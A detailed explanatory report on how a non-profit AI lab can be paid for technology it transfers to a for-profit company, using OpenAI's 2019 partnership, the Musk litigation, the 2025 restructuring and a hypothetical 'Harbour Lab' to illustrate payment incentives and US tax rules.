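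### What changed hands at OpenAI in 2019

OpenAI's non-profit instead put technology into a new partnership, OpenAI LP, and kept control of the partnership and a claim on its profits. This was a change of plan. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption told the IRS that it intended to "retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops" and did not plan to develop commercial products.

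In its tax return for 2020, republished on the website Siviq, the OpenAI non-profit wrote that it had "contributed assets to OpenAI, LP". The statement does not list the assets or give their value. In its counterclaims against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described what the laboratory had achieved by the end of 2018, including the early language model GPT-1 and a system that had beaten one of the world's best players of the video game Dota.

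The movement of staff is easier to follow. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which compiles the non-profit's tax returns from 2016 to 2024, shows that wages for staff other than executives fell from $12.2 million in 2018 to minus $1.3 million in 2019. The negative figure presumably means that the non-profit charged some of its earlier costs to the company. Two of the founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, each received $29,167 from the non-profit in 2019, which is two months' pay at the $175,000 each had earned the year before. They therefore probably joined the company's payroll around the start of March, the month OpenAI announced the partnership. In 2020 the non-profit had 11 employees, some of whom the company was also paying. The non-profit spent $13.0 million that year, including $10.25 million in grants to other charities.

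It is less clear whether the non-profit transferred much cash to the company. It received $33.6 million in donations during 2019 and ended the year with about $29 million in cash, and its net assets rose by $28.6 million. It therefore can't simply have given the company a large part of its money. However, its liabilities fell from $23.8 million to $0.3 million that year. The company may have taken over some of those debts along with cash to pay them, or the non-profit may have settled them itself.

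In return, the non-profit controlled the partnership through a general partner that it owned. OpenAI announced that the non-profit would also receive any profits above the cap on what investors and employees could earn. Brockman and Sutskever wrote, in a passage quoted by Aprill and colleagues, that success should bring "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to those investors and employees, so they expected the non-profit to receive by far the largest part if the company succeeded. Aprill and colleagues could not establish the non-profit's exact share of the partnership, but inferred from a tax disclosure that it was 50% or less. The non-profit apparently received no royalty, since ProPublica lists its royalty income as zero for every year through 2024.

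The recorded value was close to nothing. At the end of 2020 the non-profit's balance sheet, as Siviq reproduces it, had zero for intangible assets, zero for investments and $987,414 for "other assets". If the balance sheet included the interest in OpenAI LP at all, it valued it at less than $1 million. This doesn't mean that anyone had judged the technology worthless, because American accounting rules generally treat research as an expense in the year the money is spent, so technology that an organisation builds itself has little or no value in its books. Donated technology is treated differently, and the year before the transfer OpenAI had recorded a gift of intellectual property at a fair market value of $600,000, as Siviq shows.

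OpenAI wrote in its 2020 return that contracts between the partnership and the non-profit had to be on arm's-length terms or terms better for the non-profit. The rule is sound, but no valuation has been published to compare with it. A valuer in early 2019 would have had little evidence to use. The non-profit spent $91.5 million in total from 2016 to 2018, including rent and administration, which gives a crude figure for cost. It had no revenue from products or services. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later, but outsiders can't use that figure to calculate a price for the technology without knowing what share of the profits Microsoft bought.

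### Whether the non-profit was stripped or enriched

Musk, who had given the non-profit $38 million, sued over the exchange in 2024. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), his lawyers argued that the for-profit's creation and the deals with Microsoft had stripped the non-profit of meaningful resources, while Brockman obtained a stake worth $30 billion. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the lawyers said OpenAI's leaders had treated the non-profit as a "shell".

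JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026 and could not name any grants it had made. This overstates the case a little, since the 2020 return shows employees and grants, but the returns support the main point that the researchers and the research had left the non-profit.

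OpenAI's lawyers replied that the non-profit's interest had become worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded non-profits in the world. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports Brockman's argument that this value came from work done after Musk left. The growth in computing power is good evidence for that. OpenAI said GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, and donations could not have paid for many increases of that size. The court dismissed Musk's claims because they came too late, so it never decided whether the price was fair.

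The stake's value today doesn't settle whether the price was fair either, because fair market value depends on what people could reasonably expect at the time. But it does show that the non-profit was right to take a stake instead of cash. If it had sold everything in 2019 for twice what it had spent, it would have received about $183 million, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's lawyers say it now has.

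It is harder to say whether the non-profit should have received a larger stake. In his closing argument, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury, "Yeah, it had money," and then asked how much it might have had otherwise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. With the company valued at $852 billion, each additional percentage point would be worth about $8.5 billion. The non-profit's 26% after the 2025 restructuring compares well with the 10 or 20% that Manchester takes before investors dilute it. But OpenAI's non-profit had also contributed almost its entire staff, and it is not publicly known whether anyone without a stake in the company bargained on its behalf in 2019.

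The 2025 restructuring priced the non-profit's interest in OpenAI a second time, when the non-profit exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for ordinary shares. While OpenAI was still planning the change, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports that the non-profit would get a stake worth about $37.5 billion, and questioned whether that was fair. Like Harbour Lab's licence, the old claim was hard to value because it paid only if the company did extraordinarily well. The new shares gain from any rise in the company's value, so the non-profit is better off with them if OpenAI has ordinary success, but worse off if profits go far beyond the old caps.

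## What the non-profit receives and the incentives each payment creates

Two payments worth the same at signing can give the non-profit quite different interests afterwards. If Harbour Lab took a quarter of the company as payment for its X-ray model, it would lose money when the company delayed a product for more safety tests, even if its mission called for the delay. It would lose nothing from the delay if it had sold the model for cash.

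### The forms of payment

The simplest payment is a lump sum, which the company usually pays when it receives the technology. A royalty is a payment on the company's sales, owed whether or not it makes a profit. Loris.ai's promise to share revenue with Crisis Text Line was similar, as are OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, now capped at $38 billion in total, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*.

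Shares give the non-profit a stake in the company's value. The only income they pay is dividends, which come out of profit at the directors' discretion. Fast-growing companies rarely pay them, so a non-profit can own valuable shares and still struggle to pay its staff. To raise cash, it can sell some shares or borrow against them. Transformer reported that OpenAI's non-profit was considering both while the restructuring was still a plan.

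A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares reach $25, the right to buy one share is worth $15. If they stay below $10, the holder lets the warrant lapse. The contract can also make the number of shares depend on later events. The chip maker AMD granted OpenAI a warrant as part of a supply deal in October 2025, and OpenAI earns the shares in stages. The published contract describes the warrant as an incentive for OpenAI to buy large quantities of AMD's products.

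Capped returns limit how much investors can receive, and the non-profit receives any profits beyond that limit. An investor who puts in $10 million with a cap of 20 times the investment can receive at most $200 million.

The company can also promise a fixed amount of funding each year, regardless of its sales, or free use of its product. Free use costs the company little and may be worth a lot to the non-profit, but the non-profit can't pay salaries with it. OpenAI's non-profit has a broad right of this kind. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) give it access to the company's research, intellectual property, models and employees. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who criticised the restructuring, adds that the company must supply staff and resources at no cost under a support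 agreement. That agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much help the non-profit gets.

### One company under three contracts

Suppose a company has yearly sales of $100 million and costs of $80 million, before any payment to the non-profit. Under one contract, it pays a 5% royalty on sales, which is $5 million. Under a second, the non-profit owns a quarter of the shares and the company distributes all its profit after 21% tax. The tax takes $4.2 million of the $20 million profit, and the non-profit receives a quarter of the remaining $15.8 million, which is $3.95 million. Under a third, the company pays a fixed $4 million. The amounts are close enough that the non-profit might not think the choice matters much.

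Suppose the company pays radiologists $10 million to check a sample of the model's readings. Or suppose it stops selling the model for a use in which errors are dangerous, which cuts sales by $10 million without lowering its costs.

| $ million | Ordinary year | Costs rise by 10 | Sales fall by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Costs | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Profit before tax | 20 | 10 | 10 |
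| Royalty of 5% | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Quarter of profit after tax | 3.95 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Fixed payment | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A non-profit that receives the royalty has no financial reason to oppose the radiologists, since the company bears the whole cost, but the non-profit loses a tenth of its income if the company gives up a dangerous use. The non-profit also benefits from sales that the royalty makes unprofitable for the company. If a group of poor hospitals offers $10 million for a service that costs $9.7 million, the company would earn $0.3 million before the royalty and lose $0.2 million after it. The non-profit would want the company to accept, and could make the sale profitable by agreeing to a low enough royalty rate for such customers.

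Dividends give the non-profit the same interest as other shareholders in higher prices and lower spending, and either safety measure halves its income. This interest is useful if the managers are wasteful, but it creates a conflict if the non-profit is supposed to insist on expensive precautions. The conflict is smaller when the company would have to pay for an accident. If the radiologists prevented lawsuits costing $15 million, shareholders would want the company to hire them. Shareholders lose from a precaution mainly when it protects patients or the public from harm that the company would never have to pay for.

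Fixed funding gives the non-profit roughly the interests of a lender. The non-profit doesn't gain from the company's growth or lose from its safety measures, as long as the company can still pay. If the precautions cost $17 million, the profit would be only $3 million, too little to cover the $4 million payment from that year's earnings. The non-profit would then worry about costs too. A lump sum removes this concern, so it is the best payment for the non-profit's independence, but the non-profit gets nothing from later success.

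### Why shareholders fear delay

Investors price shares on the profits they expect over many years, so the value of a stake can fall sharply even when this year's profit doesn't change. A standard formula values a company by dividing next year's profit by the difference between the return investors require and the profit growth they expect. If the company will earn $15.8 million after tax next year, investors require 12% and they expect growth of 7%, the company is worth 15.8 ÷ 0.05, or $316 million, and the non-profit's 25% stake is worth $79 million.

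If the company spends an extra $10 million on safety next year and never again, the stake loses about $1.8 million. If the company instead adopts a rule of long testing before every release, investors may expect growth of only 5%. The company would then be worth 15.8 ÷ 0.07, or $226 million, and the non-profit's stake would fall by $23 million, to $56 million. Next year's royalty would be the same as before. A non-profit with shares can therefore lose much more from a policy that slows growth than from a single large expense. If it plans to sell some shares soon, it also has a reason to withhold bad news until after the sale.

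A warrant can make risk attractive to its holder. Suppose the company's shares are worth $10, and it can either carry on as it is or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave them at $18 or $2. The average is $10 either way, so a shareholder has little reason to prefer the gamble. A warrant to buy a share at $10 is worth nothing if the company carries on, but with the gamble it is worth $8 half the time, or $4 on average.

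The non-profit's claim under capped returns works in much the same way, because it pays little or nothing until profits pass a very high threshold. If money were its only concern, the non-profit should want the company to gamble on extraordinary success, which is a strange incentive for an organisation whose job is to be cautious. The cap has a better effect on investors, who gain nothing from pushing the company further once they have received their maximum, but they may be many years and billions of dollars away from it.

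### Whether a funding commitment is binding

US courts generally don't enforce a promise to make a gift, because the donor received nothing in return. They make more exceptions for charities, mainly when a charity has relied on the promise, for example by signing a building contract. A promise made in exchange for something is much easier to enforce. If Harbour Health promises $1 million a year in the same contract that gives it the licence, the lab has granted the licence in return for the promise and can sue if the money doesn't arrive. If the company announces the same sum in a press release a month later, it has probably only promised a gift.

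Elon Musk's promise to OpenAI shows how little an announced commitment may be worth. In 2015, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for the new non-profit. In an email published by OpenAI (2024), Musk wrote that they needed a much larger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

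Musk conceded at the 2026 trial that he had said he would commit up to a billion dollars, The Verge reported. He gave $38 million, and explained that he had lost confidence in the organisation's leaders. In a 2023 post he put his donations at about $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). This left OpenAI without a signed pledge it could use to claim the rest of the money, and Musk without written conditions on how OpenAI used the $38 million. The wording was also weak, because a promise of "up to" $1 billion can be met by giving almost nothing. Musk's offer to cover any shortfall was stronger, but it specified no amount or date.

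Full payment would probably not have kept OpenAI a pure non-profit for long. Musk wrote in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### Conditions and influence

Conditions can make even a binding contract nearly worthless. A promise of "up to $1 million a year, subject to the board's approval" does not oblige Harbour Health to pay anything. A share of "profits available for distribution" shrinks whenever the managers raise their own salaries. Harbour Lab would do better with a fixed sum, a due date and a clause that carries unpaid amounts forward with interest. The company can reasonably require the lab to spend the money on research and publish its accounts. But if the company can also stop paying when the lab damages "the company's reputation", the lab risks losing its funding by publishing a study of the model's errors.

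A payer with full discretion doesn't need such a clause. If Harbour Health decides each December whether to renew the funding, the lab's director will hesitate to publish that study in November, even if nobody threatens to withdraw the money.

OpenAI says that in late 2017 Musk wanted a majority of the shares in a planned for-profit company, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive, and that he withheld funding during the discussions. OpenAI kept its independence because another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operating costs. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to present him badly. However, The Verge reports that, according to a deposition, his last quarterly gift of $5 million came in May 2017, which fits the account, although he kept paying rent for OpenAI's office until 2020.

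### If the company fails or changes hands

A binding commitment makes the non-profit a creditor, which puts it ahead of shareholders if the company fails but usually behind any bank whose loan is secured on the company's assets. Suppose Harbour Health collapses owing $6 million to such a bank, $10 million to suppliers and $4 million in unpaid funding to the lab, and its assets sell for $9.5 million. The bank takes its $6 million, and the remaining $3.5 million covers a quarter of the other debts, so the lab receives $1 million and the shareholders receive nothing. If the company had only promised a gift, the lab would probably receive nothing either.

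Selling the company can also put the lab's funding at risk. If a buyer acquires the shares of Harbour Health, the company keeps its debts and must go on paying the lab. But the buyer may prefer to purchase only the code and the customer contracts. The funding commitment then stays with the old company, which has no business left and whose owners want to distribute the sale price. The contract should require the buyer to take over the commitment, or make all remaining payments due on sale.

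Paying in advance avoids most of these difficulties. When Harbour Health raises $30 million, the lab could require it to put $3 million in a separate account to cover the first three years. Investors would object that this money does nothing for growth, even though they had already agreed to the cost. The lab would also learn early how serious the commitment was.

### OpenAI's capped returns

OpenAI's 2019 partnership capped investors' returns. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and set it at 100 times the investment for the first round, so an early investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell.

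The non-profit's share before investors reached their caps may have been very small. Fortune (2023) cited a Semafor report on the terms of Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment, under which Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its money. After that, Microsoft would hold 49%, other investors another 49%, and the non-profit 2%.

Each new investor also increased the amount that could go to investors before the non-profit received the remainder, its larger claim. An investment of $10 billion with a cap of ten times, for example, would add up to $100 billion to that amount. The caps may also have been due to rise. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites reports in The Information and The Economist that they would increase by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years, and a cap of 100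 times would reach about 620 times in ten years.

None of this produced money for the non-profit to spend. OpenAI reported about $7.6 million in grants in its tax return for 2024. The non-profit began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

Investors eventually made removing the profit caps a condition of their funding. In 2024, OpenAI was raising $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation, and Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) reported that the valuation depended on removing the caps. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in two rounds reportedly gained the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if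 OpenAI did not shed its non-profit controls by certain deadlines. The investors had no vote, but the risk that the company would have to return this money weakened the non-profit's ability to refuse them.

### The exchange of 2025

In October 2025 the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for 26% of the shares, a stake that OpenAI valued at $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

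The $130 billion is far more than the $37.5 billion reported while OpenAI was planning the change, but almost all of the increase came from the company's rising value. A $37.5 billion stake would have been 25% of the company at its 2024 valuation of $150 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it additional shares if, after 15 years, the share price is more than ten times the starting price. The higher the price above that threshold, the more shares it receives. Reaching the threshold requires growth of about 17% a year. According to OpenAI, only the price when the warrant expires counts, so the Foundation would receive no shares under the warrant if the price rose twentyfold and then fell to nine times the starting price by that date.

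OpenAI has not published the formula. It has said that the shares and the warrant put the Foundation in a position to become the largest long-term beneficiary of its success, but the Foundation's stake would need to grow by only slightly more than one percentage point to overtake Microsoft's. The Foundation's tax filing lists $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, and the rights are presumably the warrant.

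This simplified comparison of who gained assumes that the non-profit was due 2% of profits until investors and employees had received $980 billion, and all profits after that. The $980 billion total is invented because most of the caps are undisclosed. The comparison leaves out the warrant and any new shares.

| Profits paid out over the company's life | Non-profit, old terms | Non-profit, 26% of shares | Investors and employees, old terms | Investors and employees, 74% of shares |
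|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion | $490 billion | $370 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion | $980 billion | $740 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | $344 billion | $344 billion | $980 billion | $980 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $980 billion | $7.4 trillion |

If profits total $500 billion or $1 trillion, the other owners receive about a quarter less than they would have under the old terms. At $10 trillion, they receive more than $6 trillion extra, at the Foundation's expense. The warrant would return some of this to the Foundation. But the Foundation would need about 90% of the company to match the old terms in the $10 trillion case, and OpenAI has disclosed nothing to suggest that the warrant is large enough to give it that share.

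This is why the same exchange can look both generous and scandalous. Zvi Mowshowitz counted the profits beyond the caps, and argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the non-profit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He thought a fair deal would have left it with more than half the shares, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports. Anyone who looks only at the reported 2% will see 26% as a remarkable improvement.

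The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely those profits were. If OpenAI will pay out either $500 billion or $10 trillion, the old claim is worth more on average when the chance of the larger amount is above about 2%. If the caps had first risen by 20% a year for ten years, the threshold would be about 8%. No financial adviser can reliably tell such probabilities apart.

Altman justified ending the caps by saying that they "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". If several companies compete, none of them may earn enough to reach such caps. This is a fair point, but it implies that the investors were giving up a substantial share of ordinary profits to remove a limit that would probably never affect them, evidently because they valued the extra returns they would receive if it did.

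A charity might still reasonably choose the shares. The difference between $10 billion and $130 billion could matter more to its work than the difference between $2.6 trillion and $9 trillion. It can also sell shares now, whereas the old claim might have paid nothing for decades. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, emphasised this in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the non-profit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". However, OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the old claim was largest if one company captured most of the gains. The exchange therefore gave the Foundation more money now but much less insurance against that outcome.

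The Foundation's incentives changed too. It had little to lose if the company slowed down when its share was 2% of ordinary profits, but it now owns 26% of a company worth $500 billion and loses $1.3 billion whenever that value falls by 1%. The Delaware conditions forbid the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security, but a fall in the share price still reduces what the Foundation can give away.

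New share issues can also reduce the Foundation's percentage. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% instead of 27% without recent funding rounds. Not For Private Gain points to another possible reduction, because OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares and has not specified where its own 5% would come from. The Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7% if the company issued new shares for this, or to 21% if the Foundation supplied them all.

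### The $25 billion programme

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, the Foundation also announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against the risks of AI. This is the Foundation's own spending plan, and the company has not promised to fund it. Unless the company begins to pay large dividends, the Foundation would have to raise most of the money by selling shares or borrowing against them.

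The plan therefore depends on the share price. At the October 2025 valuation, $25 billion was about 19% of the Foundation's shares. If the price halved, the same programme would use up about 38% of them. A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing.

Spending has started slowly. The Foundation's fund for community organisations gave $41 million in grants in 2025 and another $9.5 million in June 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation said in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last until about 2051.

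## How tax law treats the payments

A US non-profit may keep all of a royalty or lose about a fifth of it to tax, depending on whether it controls the company that pays it.

A charity like Harbour Lab normally pays no income tax on donations or on earnings from its charitable work. It does pay tax, usually at the corporate rate of 21%, on unrelated business income, which is profit from a trade that it carries on regularly and that doesn't serve its purpose. *Internal Revenue Code § 512* (govinfo's official text, with amendments up to December 2019) exempts several kinds of income that an owner can receive without running a business, including dividends, interest, royalties and gains from selling most property, such as shares.

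A royalty must be a payment for the use of property, not for work. If Harbour Lab's fee also covered its engineers' time maintaining the model, that part would not be a royalty, so the lab would do better to charge for the work separately. Some laboratories could earn the fee for work tax-free too, because section 512 exempts income from research done for anyone if the organisation exists mainly to do fundamental research and makes the results freely available. A lab that keeps its model weights secret would struggle to meet the requirement to make results freely available.

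### Royalties from a controlled company

Before 1969, a charity could use royalties to eliminate its subsidiary's income tax. A wholly owned company that earned $10 million could pay its parent a royalty of $10 million, deduct it as an expense and report no taxable profit. The parent owed no tax on the royalty either.

In the 10th Circuit's *The J.E. and L.E. Mabee Foundation, Inc. v. United States of America* (1976), a foundation owned an oil company that had given it rights to 70 to 80% of the income from various oil leases. The company paid all the operating costs and ran at a loss for six years, while the foundation received its share of the income untaxed. The court quoted a complaint in a 1969 House of Representatives report that such subsidiaries paid enough interest, rent and royalties "to eliminate their entire income".

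Congress responded with the rule that is now section 512(b)(13). A non-profit must pay tax on interest, annuities, royalties and rents from a company it controls, to the extent that the payment reduces the company's taxable income from business unrelated to the non-profit's purpose. The Mabee Foundation argued that the rule didn't cover its royalties because the buyers of the oil paid the foundation directly. The court disagreed, so Harbour Lab could not avoid the tax by having hospitals pay it the royalty directly.

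For this purpose, a non-profit controls a corporation if it owns more than half of the stock by vote or by value. Shares it holds through other organisations can count too. It controls a partnership if it owns more than half of the rights to profits or capital. The threshold used to be 80%, according to *For-Profit Subsidiaries of Tax-Exempt Organizations*, an IRS training text that seems to date from the 1980s.

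According to the same text, Congress left out dividends because a company pays them from after-tax profit and so can't use them to reduce its tax bill.

Suppose a company earns $10 million, all of it from unrelated business, and pays the non-profit $4 million. In the dividend column, the non-profit owns the whole company.

| $ million | No payment | Royalty, no control | Royalty, control | Dividend |
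|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's taxable profit | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Company's tax at 21% | 2.10 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
| Non-profit's tax at 21% | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Total tax | 2.10 | 1.26 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Non-profit keeps | 0 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 4.00 |
| Company keeps | 7.90 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 3.90 |

A royalty from a controlled company therefore saves no tax overall. The company deducts it, but the non-profit owes tax on it equal to what the company saved. A dividend results in the same total tax, all paid by the company.

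The non-profit owes less tax if some of the company's business would have counted as charitable work had the non-profit done it. The Tax Adviser's *Transfers Between Controlled Entities Can Provide Surprises Under Sec. 512(b)(13)* (2009) gives the example of a company that pays its parent $500,000 for the use of trademarks and earns half its income from such work, so the parent pays tax on only $250,000. If Harbour Lab could show that reading X-rays for poor hospitals served its purpose, it could reduce its tax in the same way.

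Young AI companies often lose money, and the rule is harsher on their parents when they do, because it also applies to payments that increase a company's loss. If a controlled company loses $10 million before paying its parent a $4 million royalty, the company owes no tax but the parent owes $840,000. Without the royalty, neither would have owed tax that year. The company can use the larger loss to reduce its tax in later years, if it ever makes a profit.

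### What giving up control is worth

The law taxes royalties less if the non-profit gives up control of the company. In the example, total tax falls by $840,000 a year if the non-profit's holding drops from 51% to 50%. Congress sensibly set the threshold there because outside shareholders who own half of a company would not normally let a royalty absorb its profits. But the threshold also gives a non-profit a financial incentive to give up the votes it would need to enforce its mission.

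In *Private Letter Ruling 201644019* (2016), the IRS considered a charity that sold some of its assets for cash to a new partnership with an unrelated corporation, and licensed its name and other intellectual property to the partnership. The royalty depended on revenue, with a guaranteed minimum in the first years. The IRS ruled that the royalties were untaxed because the charity, through a subsidiary, held no more than half of the partnership. The licence also gave the charity some influence by requiring the partnership to follow a guide to the charity's principles and standards. Other taxpayers cannot cite the ruling as precedent, but it suggests that a non-profit can give up ownership and still attach conditions to its licence without losing the tax advantage.

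Harbour Lab's position is less clear. It owns 40% of Harbour Health's shares, so it does not have control by value. But it appoints most of the directors, and courts usually measure voting power by the ability to elect directors. If that right is attached to its stock, the lab probably has control by vote and would owe up to $210,000 in tax on a $1 million royalty. That tax is significant, but small compared with what a non-profit might lose by letting investors choose the board.

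A non-profit that wants to keep control of the company has other ways to reduce the tax. For example, it could generally assign the model to the company for cash and pay no tax on the price, because section 512(b)(13) does not cover gains from a sale. The section would still cover interest on delayed payments. In this respect the law favours an assignment over a licence, which is unfortunate because an assignment leaves the non-profit with fewer rights over the technology.

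### The exception for contracts from 2006

In 2006 Congress softened the rule for existing contracts. If a binding written contract was in force on 17 August 2006, the non-profit pays tax only on the part of the payment above an arm's-length price. It also owes an extra 20% of that excess. Renewals on substantially similar terms qualify too. Congress extended the exception several times and made it permanent in December 2015, so the expiry dates in older guidance no longer apply.

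Mozilla formed its subsidiary in 2005, so its trademark licence could qualify if the parties signed it before the cut-off and have kept similar terms since. None of the newer AI laboratories can use the exception. Two non-profits could therefore receive the same fair royalty from companies they wholly own, and only the one with the newer contract would pay tax on it. In 2009, The Tax Adviser expressed hope that Congress would exempt all arm's-length payments, but the statute still limits the exception to old contracts.

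### When the company's business counts as the parent's

A non-profit could lose its exemption if the IRS treated a large commercial business as the non-profit's own activity, which is one reason to put the business in a separate corporation. Under a 1943 Supreme Court decision, *Moline Properties*, a corporation is a separate taxpayer if it has a real business purpose or carries on real business, and very little activity is enough. In the 2016 ruling, the IRS accepted a holding company as separate because it did strategic planning for its stake in the partnership.

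According to *For-Profit Subsidiaries of Tax-Exempt Organizations*, the IRS needs clear and convincing evidence that a subsidiary is really an "arm, agent, or integral part of the parent" before it can attribute the subsidiary's business to the parent. The text's examples of such evidence are the parent taking part in daily management, the subsidiary's directors having no independence, and the two organisations dealing with each other on terms that are not at arm's length.

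Appointing directors and voting on a merger are ordinary shareholder rights. Harbour Lab could probably also write a safety condition into the licence without much risk. It would face more risk if its director approved the company's hiring, set its prices and told its engineers what to build each week. The charity in the 2016 ruling promised the IRS that it would use only normal shareholder rights and stay out of daily management.

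This creates some difficulty for a parent that is supposed to supervise a dangerous technology. Close supervision may require access to test results and a say in individual releases, while tax advisers will want the parent to limit its involvement in the company. The parent can do both if it reserves a few specific powers and leaves the rest to the company's managers. The law allows a parent to know what its subsidiary is doing.

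Attribution also does less harm if the business itself serves the charitable purpose. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists the company's work among the non-profit's own accomplishments, including early research on the video generator Sora and free access to a model called o1-mini. The non-profit wrote that it had achieved these "through its control" of the for-profit entities. A charity that owned an unrelated business would be unwise to describe that business's output in this way, but OpenAI maintains that its company is legally bound to pursue the non-profit's mission.

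A partnership protects a non-profit from tax less than a corporation does, because the non-profit must count its share of the partnership's unrelated business income as its own, even if it receives no cash. OpenAI's non-profit held an interest in a partnership from 2019, yet it reported no unrelated business revenue on its return for 2024. The return gives no reason, but the company's losses, an intermediate corporation or a view that the business was related to the mission could each account for it.

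### Public charities and private foundations

Tax law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations. Churches, schools and hospitals are public charities because of what they do. Most other organisations have to show that they draw support from the public, and those that cannot become private foundations, which face stricter rules.

Under the usual test, at least a third of an organisation's support over five years must come from the public or from government. Gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support, unless the donor is itself a government body or a publicly supported charity. An organisation with at least 10% public support can still qualify if its other circumstances show that it is public in character. Royalties and dividends count towards total support but not public support, so a successful licence can endanger a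 non-profit's status.

Suppose Harbour Lab receives $3 million in small donations and $7 million in royalties over five years. Its public support is 30%, just under a third, so it has to rely on its circumstances. If royalties grow to $30 million and donations stay the same, public support falls to about 9% and the lab fails both versions of the test. Replacing the original $7 million in royalties with gifts from Harbour Health would barely help, because only $200,000 of the gifts would count as public support.

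An alternative test counts fees for charitable services as public support, within limits. But an organisation fails it if more than a third of its support comes from investment income, including royalties, and certain business income combined. Harbour Lab would fail in either case.

The IRS can disregard an unusually large gift. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (2026) reports a ruling that let a charity leave a substantial foundation grant out of its public support calculation and keep its status. A company's regular annual payment would be hard to describe as unusual.

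If Harbour Lab became a private foundation, the limit on business holdings would matter most. Longterm Wiki's *Excess Business Holdings of Private Foundation*, a summary of IRS guidance, gives the main limit as 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever the foundation's insiders hold. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company, and a foundation may always hold 2%. If the lab's director owned 3% of Harbour Health, the lab could keep 17% and would have to dispose of the rest. Congress added an exception in 2018 for some companies that foundations own outright, but those companies must give all their profits to charity, so the exception would not help a company with outside investors.

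### The OpenAI Foundation

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that it is therefore exempt from the rule requiring most large foundations to pay out 5% of their assets each year. On a $130 billion stake, 5% would be $6.5 billion, while the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026.

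After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, some commentators speculated that its non-profit had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, who studied OpenAI's earlier structure, argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the non-profit still qualifies as a public charity. Its tax return for 2024, the last full year before the restructuring, reported public support of 86.75%. That percentage is based on only $8.9 million of support over five years, of which $7.7 million counted as public. Nearly all of the $7.7 million arrived in 2020 and 2023.

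Gains from selling shares do not count as support. The Foundation could sell billions of dollars' worth of OpenAI stock without lowering its percentage of public support, and it would normally owe no tax on the gain. A dividend would also normally be untaxed, but it would count as non-public support. If the Foundation received $1 billion in dividends over five years, it would need $500 million in public support to stay at a third, or about $111 million to stay at 10%. Its tax status gives it a reason to prefer selling shares to receiving dividends.

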